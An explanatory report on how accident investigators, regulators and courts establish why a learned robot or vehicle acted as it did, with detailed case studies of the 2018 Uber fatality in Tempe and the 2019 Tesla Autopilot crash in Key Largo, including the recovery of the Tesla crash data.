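# What accident investigators need to know about why a learned robot or vehicle acted

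## Who investigates, what they ask, and what a learned policy changes

An accident investigation reconstructs a harmful event to find out what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. The tradition is longest in aviation, where the first national agency for investigating accidents dates from 1915 (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, *Robot Accident Investigation*, 2020). Railways and hospitals now have their own routines. The first person to die in an industrial robot accident was probably Robert Williams, at a Ford casting plant in January 1979. The US occupational health institute NIOSH counted 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015 and expected the number to grow.

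For most of that history, engineers wrote the rules that controlled the machine, and investigators could ask to see them. A growing number of robots and vehicles now run on a learned policy, which is a neural network trained on data to turn sensor readings into actions such as steering or arm movements. Nobody writes the rules by which such a network brakes or reaches, so the manufacturer has no code stating them to give investigators.

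Vehicles differ in how much of the driving they leave to the person inside. An automated driving system is hardware and software that does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as on certain streets. A driver-assistance system may steer and control speed, but a human must still supervise it.

### Five kinds of inquiry

After a serious injury several bodies may examine the same event at once, and they are not after the same thing.

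In the United States, the safety board is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent future ones. It determines the "probable cause" of an accident and issues non-binding safety recommendations. Under the rules in NTSB (2022), an investigation has no adverse parties and does not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Investigators may subpoena evidence and witnesses and copy any records they need, and the agency alone decides when and how to test evidence or extract data. That wording appears to cover a trained network as well as a brake disc. The NTSB may also admit the manufacturer as a "party", which supplies technical staff who know the product. Lawyers and representatives of insurers cannot fill that role. A party that withholds information can lose its status, and one that reviews its own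 procedures after the accident must hand over the findings. Investigators still rely on the firm whose product is in question for knowledge they lack.

The board has investigated few automated driving cases so far. In April 2026, NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed two completed cases, a 2017 shuttle collision in Las Vegas and a 2018 pedestrian death in Tempe, Arizona. Two more were open, both involving Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

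The defect regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can order a recall, which requires the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the fault. For software, the fix may be just a download. NHTSA must show that a defect exists and poses an unreasonable risk to safety, but it can do so without explaining the fault. In guidance on automated technology, NHTSA (2016) relied on a 1975 appeals court ruling, in a case against General Motors over wheels, that a defect finding may rest entirely on a component's performance record. A part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation, where "significant" means only more than trivial. The agency considers the failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, the part's importance to safe operation and the severity of the harm.

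To find an unreasonable risk, NHTSA must expect a non-negligible number of future crashes, injuries or deaths, although a very small number is enough if the fault is sufficiently dangerous. A known root cause still matters legally because, under the guidance, a software hazard with a known cause is a defect even if nothing has yet failed on the road.

NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target durations for four types of defect investigation: four months for a defect petition, eight for a preliminary evaluation, 18 for an engineering analysis and eight for a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall was adequate. NHTSA acknowledges that manufacturers often start recalls voluntarily.

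For robots in factories and warehouses the usual US investigator is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which asks whether an employer breached a duty. If a specific safety standard covers the hazard, the inspector cites that standard. If none does, the inspector can fall back on the "general duty clause", a statutory requirement to keep the workplace free from recognized hazards that are likely to kill or seriously injure. An OSHA letter, Fairfax's *Elements necessary for a violation of the General Duty Clause* (2003), lists what the agency must prove:

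- the employer failed to keep the workplace free of a hazard to which its employees were exposed;
- the hazard was recognized;
- it was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible and useful method of correcting it existed.

The company's own files can prove the second element. Safety+Health's *OSHA's General Duty Clause* lists memos, work rules and near-miss reports as ways to prove that an employer knew, but does not list an account of the machine's inner workings. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, inspectors do not have to establish exactly how an employee could be exposed to the hazard, so an unguarded robot cell could justify a citation even if nobody knows why the arm moved.

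Courts decide liability. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show, on the balance of probabilities, that someone was careless or a product was defective, and that this caused the injury. A criminal court requires stronger proof and, for most offences, a guilty state of mind. In the US, a statute bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a suit for damages, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). In aviation cases, the families' lawyers also cannot join the investigation team, and courts have upheld that policy despite the complaint that dismantling an engine spoils evidence. The lawyers get the factual material later, according to Daily Journal's *The role of the NTSB in aircraft accident litigation*. A court may therefore need its own expert to explain the machine using evidence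 that someone else chose to collect.

The company's own inquiry has the best access to the engineers, the code and the training data, but the company also sets the inquiry's terms of reference. After a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the event and the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the root cause. Quinn Emanuel's *Report to the Boards of Directors of Cruise LLC* (2024) is marked as protected by attorney-client privilege, although Cruise released it. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's. The amount of detail in such a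 review is therefore a poor guide to how much of the event it covers.

### What investigators mean by a cause

Investigators usually apply a counterfactual test to each factor, asking whether the accident would have happened without it. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Conclusions in Final Reports* (2008), following the organization's manual, defines a cause as an act, omission, condition or circumstance whose removal would have prevented the event or reduced the harm. Accidents normally require several such factors together, each necessary but not sufficient alone.

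A contributing factor has to meet a weaker test. ICAO's rules, quoted in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) by IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, require only that the accident would have been less probable or less severe without it. IFALPA wants investigators to drop the word "causes" from final reports. Governments had already argued over the word in 2008. Some thought it too exclusive, while others feared that interested parties would supply their own causes if there was no official one.

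Winfield and colleagues apply the test to an invented case. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. Repeated cleaning with disinfectant has damaged the robot's sensors, and the wireless link between the robot and her smart home's hub keeps dropping out. The investigators use why-because analysis, drawing a graph of events and conditions and checking each connection by asking whether the later event would have occurred without the earlier one. Working sensors alone would not have brought help, because the alarm had to travel over the same faulty link. The investigators' first recommendation is therefore a backup connection, and their last is to keep disinfectant off the robot.

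Real findings are less clear-cut. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two 2024 crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using the BlueCruise driver-assistance system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people in total. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle was a contributing factor. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The investigators concluded that the collision-avoidance systems would have been "more likely" to warn her sooner or mitigate the crash if she had been driving at the speed limit. They based this judgement of likelihood on the car model's results in existing test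 protocols.

Investigators often rank organisational causes above technical ones in such findings, mostly for a practical reason. Many of them picture safety as a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a defence, such as an alarm, a trained operator, a management decision or a regulation. Each has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. A software error is one hole. Why the other defences failed to stop it is a question about supervision and risk management, and fixing those also protects against the next software error, whatever it is. At Tempe, for example, the NTSB traced several contributing factors to the company's inadequate safety culture. It included the software's failure to classify the pedestrian in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause. Ranking causes this way leads to useful recommendations, but it also gives investigators less reason to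 trace the software error to its source.

### Five questions for comparing cases

Winfield and colleagues divide an investigation into three questions, one factual, one explanatory and one practical. That division is too coarse for a machine that runs on a learned policy, because "what happened" covers both the visible event and the state of the software. This report uses five questions instead, to make the cases that follow easier to compare. No agency uses the list in this form.

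Suppose that a robot vacuum cleaner drives through spilled paint and spreads it over a carpet.

1. *What happened?* It crossed the puddle at 10:14 and kept driving for six minutes.
2. *What did the system register about the scene?* Its camera software labelled the puddle "rug".
3. *Why did it act as it did on that?* A rule in its program sends it across rugs.
4. *Where did the behaviour come from?* The training pictures contained plenty of dark rugs and no spills.
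5. *What change would have prevented it?* Pictures of spills in the training set, a moisture sensor, or an owner who stayed in the room.

Witnesses and video can often settle the first question. Answering the second and third requires a record from inside the machine, and answering the fourth requires training data and engineering history that normally only the company holds. The fifth repeats the counterfactual test and can have several correct answers. An owner who buys a moisture sensor does not need to know about the training pictures. A defect regulator does not always need answers to the second, third and fourth questions, because a performance record essentially answers the first question for many events.

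### One braking decision in two designs

How hard the second and third questions are to answer depends on how the engineers built the machine. For example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) when a woman steps out from behind a parked van 40 metres ahead. Braking at a steady 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 15² ÷ (2 × 4), or about 28 metres, to stop. If it starts braking one second late, it first covers 15 metres, has 25 left, and hits her at 5 metres per second. An investigator wants to know what caused the one-second delay.

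In a modular system, the software passes named intermediate results from one part to the next. A detector turns the sensor readings into an object with a position and a size. A classifier labels the object "pedestrian". A tracker estimates the pedestrian's speed at 1 metre per second, a predictor calculates that she will be in the car's path between 2.5 and 4.5 seconds from now, a planner chooses to brake at 4 metres per second squared, and a controller applies the pressure. An investigator can read each of these results if the system recorded it. If the log has "roadside object, stationary" for the first second and "pedestrian" after that, the investigator can trace the one-second delay to the wrong label and see that the planner responded correctly to that label. The log may not explain why the classifier chose the wrong label, because classifiers are commonly neural networks themselves.

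Hand-written rules are easier still to question. In the BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB learned that Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. Ford explained that false detections of signs and bridges would otherwise cause sudden braking. Anyone can read such a rule, dispute its reasoning and change the number. But a readable rule doesn't ensure that the car records what the system did, and none of this car's data sources stored whether its speed-limit-aware cruise control was switched on or which speed limit the system had detected.

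In an end-to-end system, one trained network maps sensor input to an action or a planned path, with few or no named steps between. For the same woman and the same van, the investigator has the camera images, the late braking command, and a very large number of computed values between them, none of which is labeled "pedestrian" or "will cross". The van may have braked a second late because the network failed to detect her, because it detected her but predicted that she would wait, or because of something with no everyday name. Some developers add outputs that display detected objects, but the display can be right while the part of the network that produces the braking command depends on something else. A similar system in robotics is the vision-language-action model, a learned policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

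Researchers have several tools for examining that middle stretch. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact, such as "person ahead", from the activations. If it succeeds, the information was available inside the network, though the network may not have used it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features. Researchers hope that each feature has one meaning, so they don't have to decide in advance which facts to look for.

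An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an activation, made to see whether the action changes. An attribution map marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output, according to some mathematical measure of influence. A mechanistic explanation goes further by describing which internal states and computations led from the input to the action, and researchers can test it by changing those states and computations.

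### Does prevention need a mechanism?

People disagree about whether investigators need explanations of that kind. Some hold that behavioural evidence and good safety management are enough to prevent a recurrence. The law largely supports this view, since neither a defect finding nor a workplace citation depends on a root cause, and so does much of the practice. After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB recommended, among other things, that Ford's driver monitoring warn about accumulated short distractions and that automatic emergency braking be on whenever BlueCruise is. Ford can do both without anyone examining the inside of a neural network. A manufacturer can also test a corrected system in thousands of simulated variations of the accident and add an independent safeguard in case it fails.

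The opposing view is that nobody can trust a fix until the mechanism is known. Retraining a network to correct one behaviour alters numbers that its other behaviours also depend on, and tests cover only the situations that the testers thought of. If engineers retrain the late-braking car on recordings from the street where it hit the woman, the network may simply learn to brake on that street. The car would then pass every test but might fail to brake for a pedestrian somewhere else. A performance record would eventually expose this, but only after more failures, some of which may injure people. NHTSA's guidance partly supports this view, because it allows action on a known software cause before any failure occurs.

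A current case partly supports both views. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. NHTSA is examining whether a 2025 software recall was effective, according to Chen (2026) in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Evidence about behaviour raised doubts about the recall, as expected on the first view, but only after the remedy was already on the road. The query does not settle whether knowing the mechanism would have led to a better remedy.

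The value of a mechanistic explanation depends on how closely the tests resemble the conditions the machine will meet later, and on whether such explanations are reliable enough to add anything to more testing. A wrong explanation could do harm if it persuaded engineers to stop looking for the cause. The stakes also vary with the other safeguards in place. A fence around a robot arm protects people whatever the network computes, whereas a driverless car in traffic has fewer such safeguards, so more of its safety case relies on the network.

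## Tempe, 2018: reading a self-driving car's errors from its log

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental automated driving system. An Uber employee, the "vehicle operator", sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system and take over in an emergency. The software was modular and recorded its intermediate results, so the NTSB could trace most of its errors step by step.

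The car observed the road with cameras, radar (which measures distance and speed with radio waves) and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). The software combined their readings, tracked each object and labelled it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It assigned most objects a goal, such as continuing along a lane, and predicted their paths from those goals and their earlier positions. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's speed or course.

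### What the log recorded

The table condenses the timeline that the NTSB built from Uber's data. "Static" means that the software predicted no movement.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
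| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Static and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian. It identified a hazard only 1.2 seconds before impact and then withheld braking for one second. The operator grasped the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the crash.

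The car slowed by about 5 mph in the last second and a half for a right turn at the next intersection, which the software had planned before detecting any danger. In the speed column, this is easy to misread as a late reaction to the woman.

### How a new label erased her movement

To calculate that someone is walking across a road, software needs at least two of the person's positions and the time between them. Uber's software stored earlier positions but stopped using them to predict an object's path whenever the object's label changed. When the label changed to "vehicle" 4.2 seconds before impact, the software therefore predicted that the object would stay still.

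The predictions were not much better when the object briefly kept the same label. At 3.9 seconds it was still a "vehicle" and had a short history again, but vehicles were usually assumed to follow their lane, so the software predicted that she would travel up the left lane alongside the car. The same thing happened at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds with the label "bicycle". The system therefore switched between predicting that she would stand still and that she would move parallel to the car, wrongly predicting in both cases that she would stay out of the car's lane.

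The software also lost information when one sensor took over from another. Radar had estimated her speed 5.6 seconds before impact. When lidar picked her up 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose velocity it could not determine.

At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to pass her on the right. That plan made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds the car could no longer make the manoeuvre. The software then predicted a bicycle in the car's own lane. This suggests that even the eventual alarm came from a prediction that a cyclist would ride ahead of the car, and that the software never predicted a crossing.

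Another rule gave pedestrians no goal when they were away from a crosswalk, so the software could not assign them the intention of crossing the road there. The NTSB lists this among its reasons for the wrong prediction. But according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical account behind the final report, the system could still predict such a person's path from their observed velocity, as long as it kept labelling them a pedestrian. It never gave the woman that label, so changing the crosswalk rule alone would probably have made no difference that night. A stable and correct label might have been enough even under the old rule.

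### The last 1.2 seconds

Uber had set limits on how hard its system could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or one that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert her when that second began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

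If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash, the car braked up to the limits. If not, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not apply maximum braking to make an unavoidable crash less severe. At Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. Because of a communication delay, the data do not show whether the slowdown began before the operator took the wheel.

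Rough arithmetic suggests that the earlier errors mattered more than the one-second delay. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at about 19 metres per second and, judging by the logged speeds, was some 22 metres from the woman. Stopping at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach that deceleration. If the system had started braking immediately but kept to its own limits, the car would still have hit her at roughly 30 mph or more.

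The Volvo could brake harder than that. Tempe police calculated that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or about 9 metres per second squared, so a system free to use the brakes fully would have cut the speed much further. If the system had responded 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 74 metres away, it could have stopped in time without emergency braking, at less than 3 metres per second squared.

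### Whose evidence it was

Nearly everything known about the software's behaviour came from Uber. The company gave investigators data from the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data, which they used to build the timeline. It also explained the software's rules. The three members of the group responsible for the automation report were an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group and a senior technical adviser from Volvo.

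Investigators had a second source only for the car's movements. Volvo's control modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and the NTSB found that the two records agreed. The modules did not record what Uber's software had labelled the woman or where it predicted she would go. That month, the NTSB's chairman told the US Senate that manufacturers controlled access to such data after a crash and that no commercial tool let investigators read it independently (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

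The account also changed as the investigation went on. Two months after the crash, NTSB's *Preliminary Report* gave the labels as unknown object, vehicle and then bicycle, and said the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. It relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled under computer control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the operator. In the final report, the first label is "vehicle" and the labels alternate. That report says the system would withhold braking for one second, then brake only if that could prevent the crash, and that it gave the operator a late alert. The NTSB had warned that it might correct the early version. The change in how braking was described matters a great deal to anyone deciding what to fix. Investigators needed Uber's engineers as well as the log to learn the exact rule.

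The automation report's table starts with radar labelling the woman a vehicle, but its text gives her initial label as "other". The discrepancy probably reflects the change from radar to lidar and does not affect the main finding.

There is still good reason to believe the timeline, because it was embarrassing for Uber. A company trying to mislead investigators would probably not have invented a fault that made its software discard a pedestrian's recent positions. Investigators had stronger evidence of the operator's behaviour because it came from several sources. She told them that she had been attending to the tablet operators used to communicate with the system. But the tablet's data showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and streaming records that police obtained from the content providers showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. An inward-facing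 camera had recorded her looking down for most of the last six seconds.

### Uber's simulation as evidence of cause

Investigators asked Uber how its later software would have handled the same crash, and Uber ran a simulation with a version from September 2018. Uber reported that the software detected the woman and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which Uber said would have prevented the crash.

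This is useful evidence that better software could have coped with the situation. As evidence about which fault caused the crash it is much weaker, because Uber had changed many things at once:

- The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed.
- It could give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.
- It combined the sensor readings differently.
- It no longer suppressed braking, could brake hard to soften a crash, and could build up braking four times as fast.

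NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* adds that Uber had improved the software for detecting pedestrians and bicycles. The simulated version contained further changes, which the NTSB describes only as "other changes". Some of the work on the system had been planned before the crash.

The simulation's most important result is the correct label. If the new software labelled the woman a pedestrian early and kept that label, it made little or no use of its new way of handling label changes. It also had little or no use for the emergency rules, since a car that starts braking gently 4 seconds before a potential impact never reaches an emergency. The simulation therefore provides the least evidence about the faults that the log had exposed most clearly. Its success may have come mainly from the improved detection software, about which the NTSB published almost nothing.

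Separating the causes would have taken several runs of the old software on the crash data. In one run, Uber could have changed only the history rule, leaving the labels to alternate as they did that night. In another, it could have changed only the classifier. If each change alone had made the car brake in time, engineers would have known that they had two independent protections. The NTSB does not describe any such runs.

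It is also unclear what Uber simulated. The automation report describes a simulation of the sensor data from the crash, while the final report describes a simulation of the circumstances, including the surroundings and the woman's known positions. If Uber simulated the sensor data, the new classifier had to interpret the same imperfect readings as the old one. If Uber reconstructed the scene, the classifier may have received cleaner, artificial readings, and a correct label would be weaker evidence. Uber chose the software and ran the test itself, and the result, unlike the timeline, was in its favour.

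Volvo also simulated what its factory-installed collision warning and automatic braking would have done. Uber's system switched those functions off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. In 20 simulations that varied the woman's walking speed and angle, Volvo's automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

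Volvo had an interest in that result as well, and its model assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, recreated the crash on a closed course with a real car of the same model and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Tests by Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, on another Volvo with the same generation of technology also supported the claim. The case for leaving Volvo's braking switched on is therefore stronger than the case for any one of Uber's software changes, even though it didn't require looking inside Uber's classifier.

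### Why the label kept changing

Neither the final report nor the automation report explains why the classifier's output changed so often. The NTSB comes closest when it remarks that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. That is true, but it would apply equally to any other mistake the classifier could have made.

In the NTSB's fuller description, the system identified pedestrians away from crosswalks but gave them no goal, which makes the crosswalk rule part of path prediction. The NTSB also wrote, in a sentence that has misled readers, that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. An article in an AI newsletter, *Blind Spot*, took this to mean that the model used closeness to a crosswalk as a feature for recognising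 pedestrians. The sentence can be read that way, but neither report establishes that the classifier used crosswalks.

The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the classifier did rely on crosswalks, engineers would have to remove that dependence, and everyone crossing elsewhere was at risk until they did. Other explanations are just as plausible. A person beside a bicycle has some of the outline of both, and the training data may have contained few examples, in which case the remedy would be more pictures of people pushing bicycles. Or the laser returns from a dark-clothed figure at 80 metres may have been too sparse, and the remedy would be a better sensor.

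More evidence about the classifier might have helped investigators choose between these explanations. The published timeline gives only the label the classifier chose at each moment, without its confidence in that label or the next most likely one. Choosing "vehicle" by a narrow margin over "pedestrian" would be a different fault from choosing it with near certainty. The NTSB also published nothing about the training data, or even the type of classifier. It mentions machine learning only when discussing the development of automated driving in general.

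The final timeline also omits the cameras' contribution. It attributes every label to radar or lidar, although the software was supposed to combine all three sensors. Soon after the preliminary findings came out, the blogger Brad Templeton asked what the visual part of the system had done and whether the software had recognised the radar and lidar signals as the same object (*Did Uber really botch the switch to one driver*, 2018). The timeline partly answers the second question, since the lidar detection started with no history. Templeton also noted a leaked explanation that the system had dismissed the woman as a "false positive", something real enough to detect but safe to ignore. Neither report confirms or rejects this explanation.

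### Would a deeper explanation have changed the findings?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It reasoned that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. The woman appears in the car's forward video only about 2 seconds before impact, but the video was darker than the real scene. When police repeated the approach at night, driving slowly, an officer could see a stand-in from 637 feet away.

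The NTSB traced three contributing factors to Uber's safety culture: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a failure to guard against complacency. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage. The reviews it did carry out between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's videos. Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed to the crash, as did the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

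The six recommendations listed on the NTSB's case page follow that ranking. In two of them, the NTSB asks NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads and to evaluate those assessments. In two more, it asks Arizona to make developers apply for permission with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. In the fifth, it asks the association of state vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same, and in the last, it asks Uber to finish setting up a safety management system. The NTSB does not mention classification, tracking history or braking limits in any of them.

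A deeper account of the classifier would probably not have changed any of these six recommendations. The NTSB already understood one software fault in detail, the loss of history, and made no recommendation about it. Uber had fixed that fault by then, but other developers might have had it too, and by January 2019 California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with an operator on board. The NTSB chose to reach those developers through regulators instead. It expected experimental software to fail, and held that the danger from a failure depended on the other safeguards around it. Sumwalt also acknowledged that a "vision test" for such systems would be difficult to devise, which left the agency without an obvious technical standard to recommend.

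If investigators had shown that the classifier failed on people pushing bicycles in general, they could also have recommended that every developer test for that weakness. They could have told Uber whether its September software had removed the weakness or only handled this one crossing correctly. Uber's return to the road did not show which, because the company resumed testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, with two people in each car and Volvo's automatic braking switched on.

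## Key Largo, 2019: recovering a crash record, and the rules on what must be recorded

Uber gave the Tempe investigators its log, and they needed the company's help mainly to interpret it. After a crash in Key Largo, Florida, a year later, the victims' lawyers could not get the most useful record. The car had sent it to Tesla within moments of the crash, but Tesla told the lawyers it did not have the record.

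On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting. He had switched on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers within the lane and controls speed. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts.

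### Losing and finding the snapshot

When a Tesla crashes, its computer normally packs the relevant data into a single file, the "collision snapshot", and sends it to the company. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index its contents by the ID number of the car's Autopilot computer and by trip number. Tesla can use these data to produce an "augmented video", camera footage overlaid with what the software detected and planned. The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, describes this process and the dispute that followed.

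Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the upload worked. Tesla's system sent the car an automatic confirmation, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. A file marked for deletion usually stays readable until the computer overwrites it.

About two months later, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took the computer behind the wrecked car's centre screen and the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied some data to Riso's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never powered on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, testified that powering it on starts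 automatic processes, possibly including a software update, that put the snapshot at risk.

From May 2023 onwards, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla produced video from the forward camera and a diagnostic log. It said it had searched for the snapshot under both index numbers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for more than five years. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected that he would do exactly that if he wanted to destroy the evidence.

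He worked instead from a forensic copy, a duplicate of the computer's memory that he could search without altering the original. Within minutes he found the snapshot, still marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

The reason Tesla's own search failed is still disputed. A Tesla software engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database, and the plaintiffs alleged a cover-up. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. She refused to enter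 judgment against Tesla or to treat a defect as proven, partly because, three months before trial, the plaintiffs already had everything they had asked for. Her order settles the question of intent for the purpose of sanctions, but it does not explain why searches of both indexes found nothing.

The recovery depended on a lot of luck. Police had kept the parts, nobody had overwritten the file, and the plaintiffs could pay for an expert. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman, who had no direct knowledge of the case, describes a second possible source in Teslas, a small memory card behind the dashboard. It can hold data going back to the day of purchase, but the format is proprietary and the data is "super painful" to extract. Insurers also often sell wrecked cars for parts. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla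 has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What the snapshot could answer

The augmented video that greentheonly made from the snapshot shows the software detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also shows the planned path running through the Tahoe. Both sides agreed that the car had also detected the stop sign, the stop line and the edge of the road. The car gave McGee no audible alert about any of them and never applied its emergency brakes. The plaintiffs said separate log data showed the radar detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away.

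Those distances matter a great deal at 62 mph, or about 91 feet per second. If they are distances to the point of impact, and the brakes act at once, the car needed the following steady deceleration to stop in time:

| Detection | Time left | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, 350 feet | 3.8 seconds | 3.6 metres per second squared |
| Vehicle in video, 170 feet | 1.9 seconds | 7.4 metres per second squared |
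| Pedestrian in video, 116 feet | 1.3 seconds | 10.9 metres per second squared |

The first is moderate braking and the second is an emergency stop. The third is probably more than the tyres could deliver. A system that waited until it had identified a person could therefore only have made the crash less severe, while one that responded to the radar had ample time to avoid it.

The snapshot and the other logs provided an almost complete answer to the first of the five questions, what happened. They also provided a good answer to the second, what the system registered about the scene, because the software produced named results, such as "pedestrian", that the car could store. The third question, why the system acted as it did on what it registered, was much harder to answer. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before impact, with a visual alert, and the car gave no cause. At that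 speed, the car was some 150 feet from the Tahoe when Autopilot shut off, so the shutdown came between the two detections in the video. The timing may be a coincidence.

Tesla explained the lack of braking by the system's design. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that cruise control does not brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator, as McGee was, and that automatic emergency braking responded only to hazards in the car's own lane. The plaintiffs disputed that the accelerator had disabled emergency braking. Both sides accepted that McGee had not pressed the pedal beyond 20%, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. The lane explanation is hard to reconcile with the planned path, which ran straight through an object that the braking system supposedly treated as outside the lane. The two functions may have used different definitions of where the car was going. Moore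 never gave a firm opinion that emergency braking should have triggered.

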